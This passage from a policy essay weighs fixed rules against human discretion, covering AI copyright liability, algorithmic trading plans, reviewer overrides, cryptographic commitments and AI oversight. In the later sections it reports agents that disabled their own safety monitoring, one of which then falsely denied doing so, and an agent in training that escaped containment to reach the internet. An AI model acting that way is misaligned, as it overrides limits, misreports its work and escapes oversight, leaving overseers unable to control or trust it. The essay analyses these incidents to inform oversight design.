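This evidence shows how learned models differ from Cablevision's recorder, which made the same recording each time. If a prompt yields a recognizable copy only once in a hundred tries, 176 tries will yield at least one about 83 percent of the time, but the user cannot choose which try it will be. The court attributed the copies to the model's training data and architecture, and so to Suno. It also rejected the two defenses discussed above, finding that Suno was not a neutral host, because it played an active part in generating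 the music, and that its copies were not exempt as temporary ones, partly because they had independent economic significance.

Neither Munich judgment was final as of August 2026, and OpenAI had appealed. But Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on Gemini would also hold a provider responsible in some cases for what its chatbot produces. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) reports that one line of Chinese decisions likewise considers how much control a provider has over users' inputs and the resulting outputs.

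American law is less settled. In February 2026, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, asked a New York federal court to dismiss claims by the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. It argued that users' queries, not "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", caused any infringing answers (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026)). It has since made much the same argument against CNN. When Perplexity first raised the defense, no court had tested it on a generative search engine, according to Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield*.

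Other cases have moved forward without settling the point. In November 2025, a judge let publishers sue the AI company Cohere directly over "substitutive summaries" of their articles (Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025)), but a ruling at that stage means only that a claim is plausible. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), music publishers asked a California court to find that Anthropic "engaged in volitional conduct", and the court scheduled a hearing for 21 October 2026.

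Much depends on which choice counts as the cause of the copying. Pager, a legal scholar, points to the developer's "volitional act of assembling such a library" of training material. A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that the user's volitional conduct might cause the infringement. *Cablevision* partly supports the developers, because the court found the company's choice of channels too remote from any particular recording, and a developer that trains on much of the internet makes an even less specific choice. But Cablevision's customer knew which program the machine would record. A chatbot's user often asks a general question and cannot know that the answer will repeat a protected passage, so it is a stretch to say that the user chose to copy it.

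The question has become more important since March 2026, when the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for contributing to their customers' infringement (Law360, *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026*, 2026). Copyright owners who cannot sue an AI company for helping its users infringe have more reason to argue that it made the copies itself.

### An agent that sells the boss's shares

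Rule 10b5-1 lets an executive's trading plan rely on "a written formula or algorithm, or computer program". Suppose an executive who has no inside information adopts a plan in January under which a language-model agent will sell up to 5,000 of her shares a month, starting in May. The agent will choose the days and amounts after reading news about the company. The legal conclusions below are inferences from the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations and from SEC staff's answers about simpler plans.

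If the plan fixes the version of the model and its instructions, and she cannot contact the agent, the defense probably applies. The agent is an odd sort of "written formula" because nobody wrote out its criteria, but it is certainly a computer program. A court could object that the SEC listed "computer program" alongside "formula" and "algorithm" because it meant a program whose result anyone could work out. Her lawyers would then compare the agent to a broker, since the rule lets a broker choose the day of each sale without requiring the broker to be predictable.

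The news is a bigger problem because executives approve press releases. An executive who knows that the agent sells more after positive announcements could make a release more positive or publish it a week early. SEC staff rejected a company's fixed buyback formula because the company controlled one of its inputs. The same objection would apply here, so a careful plan would exclude the company's own announcements from the agent's inputs.

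Now suppose she can send the agent new prompts. In June she learns that good news is coming and writes, "Go easy this month." The agent sells 1,000 shares instead of 5,000. She clearly has no defense, because changing a plan counts as adopting a new one, and she did so while she knew the news.

The message "The board meeting has moved to the 14th" would be harder to judge. It contains no instruction, but it might change what the agent sells. Anyone can see whether a changed input matters to a formula, but an investigator would have to run a saved copy of the agent many times with and without the message and compare the sales. Because the sender must prove that her trades followed the plan, every message she sends weakens her position, whatever it says.

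Finally, the agent might be able to read her work email. If a human broker read there that a major customer was leaving, the broker could no longer choose when to sell under the plan, because the person who chooses must not know inside information. The rule contains no such condition for a computer program. It does require good faith, which a court would probably not find in a plan that connects a trading program to the company's secrets. This loophole doesn't depend on AI, since a one-line formula could sell 5,000 shares whenever the internal sales figures fell. But an agent with broad access to her files might find the figures without anyone planning it, which makes bad faith harder to prove.

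### Does a learned model bring discretion back?

The general case against treating learned models as automatic processes can be set out in five steps:

1. Some laws protect an automated process because nobody can choose the outcome of an individual case once it is running.
2. That protection made sense because a fixed rule settled each case.
3. Nobody writes such a rule for a learned model. Its instructions leave several outcomes open, and the model produces one of them.
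4. Choosing among outcomes that the rules leave open is what a person with discretion does.
5. The law should therefore treat a learned model like that person and deny it the protection.

The first step describes *Infopaq* and Rule 10b5-1 fairly well, but it describes volitional conduct poorly, because that doctrine concerns who caused the copy. The second step is true of timers but not of all trading plans, since Rule 10b5-1 has always allowed brokers to use their judgment.

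Defenders of learned models can dispute the third step. The developers wrote no rule for each case, but once they freeze a model, its parameters and the input determine the output, apart from any randomness they add on purpose. An investigator can then replay a decision, which is impossible with a clerk. Getting identical results in practice takes some engineering. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab turned off the deliberate randomness in a language model, asked it the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, because the arithmetic varied slightly with how many requests the server was handling at once. After they rewrote the software that caused this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

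Replay explains what a model did with an input it has already received. For new inputs, an outsider must rely on tests, which can estimate an error rate but can't guarantee correct behavior. If a model deletes the right files in 3,000 representative tests without a mistake, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every million copies could remain undeleted. A court that wanted the certainty described in *Infopaq* might not accept that risk, though a badly maintained timer could fail more often.

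In AG München (2026), a local court judgment about AI-generated works, one party argued that neither users nor developers can foresee in detail how an AI system reaches a result. The same is true of a clerk, but that comparison helps only where the law already allows a person to do the task, as Rule 10b5-1 allows a broker. Under *Infopaq*, a firm does not get the exemption if a clerk decides when to delete, so showing that a model is as predictable as a clerk does not help it qualify.

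The better reply disputes the fourth step, because these laws do not rule out every choice. The court in *Infopaq* was especially concerned about choices by the person who uses the works, and Rule 10b5-1 excludes the executive's influence while allowing a broker's. A model has no interest of its own in selling shares or keeping old newspaper articles. If the law restricts only choices by the interested party, an unpredictable model may be acceptable as long as that party cannot steer it.

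The difficulty is that the party with an interest in the outcome often trains the model. Infopaq, for example, could have trained a model to decide how long its process "needed" each extract, and rewarded it for keeping those that customers later asked about. Software would still have deleted every extract without human intervention, as the court required, but the most valuable ones would have lasted longest, even though nobody at Infopaq had decided to keep any of them. The publishers would then have had to rely on the separate rule that a copy must not outlast what the process needs, and to argue about that need with the company that had trained the model to determine it.

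## When removing human discretion adds assurance

A company that trains a model to make its decisions can steer those decisions without deciding any individual case. Letting people overrule the model is one remedy, but it helps only if their overrides correct more harm than they cause.

### When overrides make decisions more accurate

Suppose a city uses software to decide on emergency rent grants, and reviewers may reverse any refusal. Let *p* be the share of refusals that are wrong. Reviewers fix a share *d* of the wrong refusals and spoil a share *f* of the right ones by paying people who don't qualify. If all errors cost the same, the reviewers help only if

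*pd > (1 − p)f*

The left side is the share of all refusals they fix, and the right side is the share they spoil. For example, suppose that *p* is 5%, *d* is 40% and *f* is 3%.

| | Of 10,000 refusals | Reviewers reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Right refusals | 9,500 | 285 |

The city gains 2.0 percentage points of accuracy from the wrong refusals its reviewers correct and loses 2.85 from the right ones they overturn, so its error rate rises from 5 to 5.85 percent. The reviewers are not especially bad. They leave 97 percent of right refusals alone, but right refusals outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one. Their catch rate of 40 percent is also realistic, since Dissanayake's programmers caught about the same share of hidden defects.

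Only 200 of the 485 reversals were correct, or 41 percent. When all errors are equally serious, reversals help if more than half of them are correct. A city may find this version of the test easier to use, because it has to recheck only the cases reviewers changed.

Reviewers who improve decisions can start to make them worse when the software gets better. If 10 percent of refusals were wrong, reviewers would gain 4.0 points by correcting wrong refusals and lose 2.7 by overturning correct ones. They break even when about 7 percent are wrong, and below that they do more harm than good. A city that tested its reviewers when it bought the software should therefore test them again after every major update.

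Reviewers also do better if they see only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 percent of the refusals that applicants contest are wrong. At the same rates, reviewing only contested refusals would gain 8.0 points and lose 2.4. This is one reason to offer people an appeal instead of reviewing every case.

Reviewers who make decisions less accurate can still be worth having if the mistakes they correct cost more than the ones they introduce. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a family that gets evicted $5,000, while a wrong grant costs the city $1,000. In the original example, the reviewers' 200 corrections save $1,000,000 and their 285 new mistakes cost $285,000, for a net saving of $715,000. At these rates, reviewers are worth having whenever a wrong refusal costs at least one and a half times as much as a wrong grant.

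Now suppose the software blocks commands from an AI agent that it classifies as dangerous, and reviewers with the same rates may release blocked commands. They would release 200 harmless commands and 285 dangerous ones. If a dangerous command can destroy a company's records and a blocked harmless one wastes ten minutes, the company should not let these reviewers release anything. They might still be useful for blocking commands that the software allowed. It can make sense to allow overrides in only one direction, as when a train engineer may go slower than the automatic limit but not faster.

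### What accuracy leaves out

Someone with accurate judgment can still abuse discretion if she has a stake in the outcome. An executive who cancels a planned sale of her shares just before good news has made no mistake, and the better her judgment, the more other investors lose. Error rates also barely register rare abuses. If a health inspector skips her brother's restaurant once in a thousand inspections, the city's figures hardly change, but every other owner has a reason to distrust the inspections.

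Even an honest inspector has trouble proving that she chose fairly which kitchens to inspect, because a dishonest inspector could give equally good explanations for her choices. A published rule would solve this problem, but owners would then know when the inspector was coming and clean the night before. The city needs to keep its rule secret during the year and still prove afterwards that it followed the rule.

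### Proving that the city followed a secret rule

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), which they published as a law review article the next year. It uses a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see. In the simplest version, the city would take four steps:

1. In January it writes its rule in a file and adds a long random number.
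2. It computes the file's hash value, a short string like those that identify known images, and publishes the string.
3. During the year it chooses restaurants by the rule.
4. In December it releases the file. Anyone can compute the hash value again and compare it with the one from January.

The city cannot swap the rule during the year, because finding a different file with the same hash value would take impossibly long. The random number keeps the rule secret. Without it, a restaurant owner could compute the hash values of a few thousand plausible rules and look for a match.

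Some rules must stay secret for longer, such as those for choosing which tax returns to audit. For these, an agency can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors, without telling him which is which. He hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would guess correctly twenty times in a row less than once in a million attempts. Computers can prove statements about calculations in a similar way. According to *Accountable Algorithms*, an agency can use such proofs to show that it validly applied a decision policy even if all or part of the policy is secret.

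Kroll and colleagues also want policymakers to define *invariants*, facts about a system that hold whatever its input. For restaurant inspections, an invariant could be that the owner's name never affects the choice. An overseer could then check that fact without reading the whole program.

Commitments could also make lotteries, such as the Polish one for assigning judges to cases, easier to check. Suppose twelve judges are numbered 0 to 11. Before anyone files a case, the ministry commits to a secret number, say 7. After the filing, it adds a number from that evening's national lottery, say 33, and divides the total by 12. The remainder is 4, so judge 4 gets the case. The ministry chose its number before the lottery, and the parties filed without knowing either number, so neither could steer the result. The ministry could still remove a judge from the list beforehand, as happened to Waldemar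 Żurek.

An agency could also cheat by publishing fifty commitments and later opening the one that suits it, or by claiming that it made a commitment earlier than it did. The agency therefore needs a public record that nobody can alter. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) uses a blockchain, a shared ledger, to prevent back-dating when both the records and the rules are secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to court-ordered surveillance, where publicity could alert the suspect. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions, prove that these were consistent with each other, and release totals without exposing any one case.

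Proving that a rule was followed does not show that the rule is good. The Australian government could have committed to Robodebt's flawed averaging formula and proved that it applied the formula correctly to every debt. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) makes a similar objection to Kroll and colleagues, arguing that constraints set in advance cannot guarantee an unbiased result because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

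A commitment works on a learned model too, because a file of billions of numbers also has a hash value. An executive whose trades depend on a frozen model could prove that nobody had retrained it since January. Investors would still have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

### Five conditions for removing discretion

Removing discretion is most likely to make a process more trustworthy when five conditions hold. Each has determined whether at least one of the legal schemes above succeeded.

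1. Someone can specify the right outcome in advance. German tax law does so for a routine assessment but not for a hardship waiver.
2. The inputs are reliable. Robodebt's were not, since it worked from annual incomes.
3. The interested party cannot change or cancel the rule. Trading plans fail this condition because executives may cancel them.
4. Other people can check that the process followed the rule. Poland's lottery failed this for several years, while the ministry kept the algorithm secret.
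5. People can appeal against errors or reverse them. France insists on this for automated government decisions.

Reviewers who have information the software lacks can partly make up for vague rules and bad inputs. They are much less useful when the problem is an interested party that employs them. If a company can rewrite its rule at will, having one of its managers approve each result does not make the company more trustworthy.

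An automated process can fail a condition and still be better than human discretion. A reactor must shut itself down if operators would be too slow, even though its designers cannot foresee every accident. Regular tests and backup equipment partly make up for this. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive but reversible, which also helps justify automating the decision.

The third and fifth conditions are in tension, because a rule that nobody can change can't be fixed if it proves flawed. One solution is to let someone without a stake make the fix. Another is to apply changes only to later cases, or only after a delay, so that the interested party cannot use them to escape a result it already expects.

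### Sorting the tasks of AI oversight

Most proposals for overseeing AI combine several tasks under one name. The conditions suggest different answers for each.

| Task | Fixed, human or mixed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging what a model does | Fixed | Staff can say in advance what to record, and a gap is hard to fill later |
| Limiting what a model can reach | Fixed, with rare exceptions | The model and its users have reasons to want more access |
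| Halting a model automatically | Mixed | A rule can stop it faster, but a person should judge whether to restart it |
| Waiting before a new use | Fixed minimum | Anyone can count days, if they know when the count began |
| Deciding whether to release a model | Mixed | A test score can start a review but rarely settles it |
| Judging an incident | Human | Nobody can list every cause and remedy beforehand |
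| Hearing an appeal | Human | The person affected may have facts that the system lacks |

Logging is the easiest case. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all critical activities in its AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior. But a log helps only if its warnings reach someone who must respond, as Studco discovered when its payments were misdirected. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. When OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026, TechSpot reported an estimate that monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A team with a deadline would be tempted to use that computing power for something else, so the team should not decide how much to monitor.

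### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), a user told one agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and during a later repair the agent took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The second agent disconnected a program from the monitor while moving it to a new system, so that the program would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not disconnected it.

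Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, so they used discretion, and used it badly. OpenAI thinks this may have been "benign" over-persistence in finishing the task, but it has no satisfying explanation. The remedy doesn't depend much on the motive. A rule can settle beforehand whether a monitored agent may switch off its monitor, because the answer is the same in every case.

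Instructing the agent to follow that rule would be weak, since the agent would still have to interpret the instruction. An access limit is stronger because it blocks the agent from making the change. The harder problem is that programmers sometimes have good reasons to alter a program's monitoring, such as when they replace an old system. Someone outside the task could approve those changes, and an automatic test could then confirm that alerts still arrive. Neither the approval nor the test should rely on the agent's account of its work.

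### Stopping a model

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down. Nuclear engineers apply the same principle when they design control rods to drop as soon as the power fails. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a monitoring model can either alert staff or pause the job, depending on how serious the problem looks.

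The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the model. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on September 20 that shows why this matters. An agent in training found a gap in its containment and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes later, and an employee acknowledged it within three minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

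If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference. An automatic halt that took 35 seconds would have ended the run less than 13 minutes after the agent first got through. OpenAI has since cut its training off from the internet, and a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects a connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The September failure is a reason to test such a halt regularly rather than go back to relying on staff.

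An automatic halt also makes sense because stopping a harmless job wastes some computing time, while letting a dangerous one continue may hurt people outside the company. Restarting requires human judgment, because someone has to work out what went wrong and whether the repair is good enough. A team with a deadline to meet is a poor choice to make that decision.

American politicians disagree about who should control an AI kill switch. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, which know their systems best and lose the most by using it. A California executive order directs state officials to promote a switch for the most advanced models and check regularly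 that it works. None of these measures would fully control a model that runs in data centers around the world, including some that its developer doesn't run.

### Waiting before using a new model for research

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. The worry is that this process could speed up until people no longer understand or control it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws to limit the pace and describes voluntary first steps by Anthropic, which he runs. One is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

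A waiting period, as in insider trading law, replaces a difficult judgment with a count of days. But Anthropic still decides when training has ended, which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capabilities. Someone testing the new model for bugs may learn things that help to build its successor. Outsiders also cannot see when training ends or when the model is first used. Anthropic could publish a cryptographic commitment to the finished model on the day training ends, which would prove that this version existed by then, though not that it was the last. Evaluators who work inside the company with access much like an employee's, as some now do at Anthropic, could check the logs for early use.

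The wait is also short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that over six generations of models it would buy only 84 days before AI escapes human control. He thinks Anthropic should wait longer whatever its competitors do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favorable. His group's forecasting model gives these median delays:

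| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also values the 14 days as practice, which seems right, because a company that has never waited does not know which of its teams will ask for exceptions.

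Amodei's proposed law would set a minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. This is a sensible mix of a fixed rule and human judgment, because the agency would not profit from a shorter wait. Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei may extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). However, nothing outside the company prevents Anthropic from shortening that delay.

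### Safety rules that a company can revise

Several AI companies have published frameworks that state what they will do when their models become more dangerous. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these typically include conditions for halting development and plans to update the policy itself. An update can undo the halting conditions. If a company promises to stop when a model scores 70 on a test of dangerous abilities, but may raise the limit to 80 after the model scores 72, the promise binds the company only when it would lose little by stopping.

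Anthropic's framework is the best-documented example. It has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that early versions implied the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. A footnote made an exception, at first for extreme emergencies and later for when a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped the pause commitment. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

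Anthropic had two main reasons. If it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. The old thresholds also gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached them, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Thresholds in general share this second weakness, since even a rule that nobody can amend does little if an interested party decides whether its conditions have been met.

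Williams and Freund came to judge the revision more kindly. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also note that breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not cause the same alarm. The new framework adds regular risk reports and public safety goals, but Anthropic mostly assesses its own progress. Amodei has similarly conceded that in company reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

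Anthropic makes changes to its policy and goals easy to follow. A page updated on December 2, 2026 links to versions of the policy with the changes marked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps an archive of goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". Others can therefore check what the company promised and when, but they learn that it has weakened a promise only after the change, as investors do when an executive cancels a plan.

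OpenAI keeps discretion at a different point. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders may approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version would also let OpenAI consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Both companies have now allowed competitors' conduct to loosen their rules, which may be dangerous even if it is rational for each company individually.

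There is a good argument against fixing these thresholds completely. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become too dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument for safety that outsiders can assess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets a similar goal but warns that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The first condition therefore fails here, and a rule that approved any model that passed a list of tests would give false assurance.

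Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check a numerical limit, whereas a safety argument requires experts to agree. But the limit is cruder, since it slows safe and dangerous research alike, and better algorithms can get more from the same machines. The two approaches could work together, with a fixed limit on the overall pace of research and human judgment about each model.

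Companies could also make their frameworks more credible while keeping the ability to change them. They could apply stricter rules immediately but delay looser ones by, say, 90 days and apply those only to models they had not begun to train. Companies might refuse this arrangement because a competitor's breakthrough could put them at a disadvantage during the wait. Because they could also repeal the waiting rule itself, it would need the backing of a law or a contract with someone who could enforce it.

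A law that adopted such rules would have to say whether following them protects a company from lawsuits. Amodei thinks it should not, and Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. They are right as long as nobody can write a complete list of precautions. A safe harbor would protect a company that met the listed conditions even if it ignored an obvious danger that lawmakers had missed.

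### Incidents and appeals

Judging an incident requires the most discretion. After the September escape, OpenAI had to decide whether the agent's behavior revealed a deeper problem, and it chose not to resume training that model. No rule written beforehand would have settled this reliably. But the company was judging its own product, and a serious finding would be expensive. Fixed rules can govern the steps around the judgment, such as preserving the logs, notifying an outside body and publishing a report by a deadline. OpenAI published its report within a week.

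Appeals need a person for a different reason. A reviewer can get information that an automatic filter never had, and has enough time to use it. Suppose a filter closes a biologist's account because her questions about a virus resemble those of someone building a weapon. She can explain that she works at a vaccine laboratory, and the reviewer can call the laboratory. The account should stay closed until the call is over, and the reviewer should probably not be able to switch off the filter for everyone.
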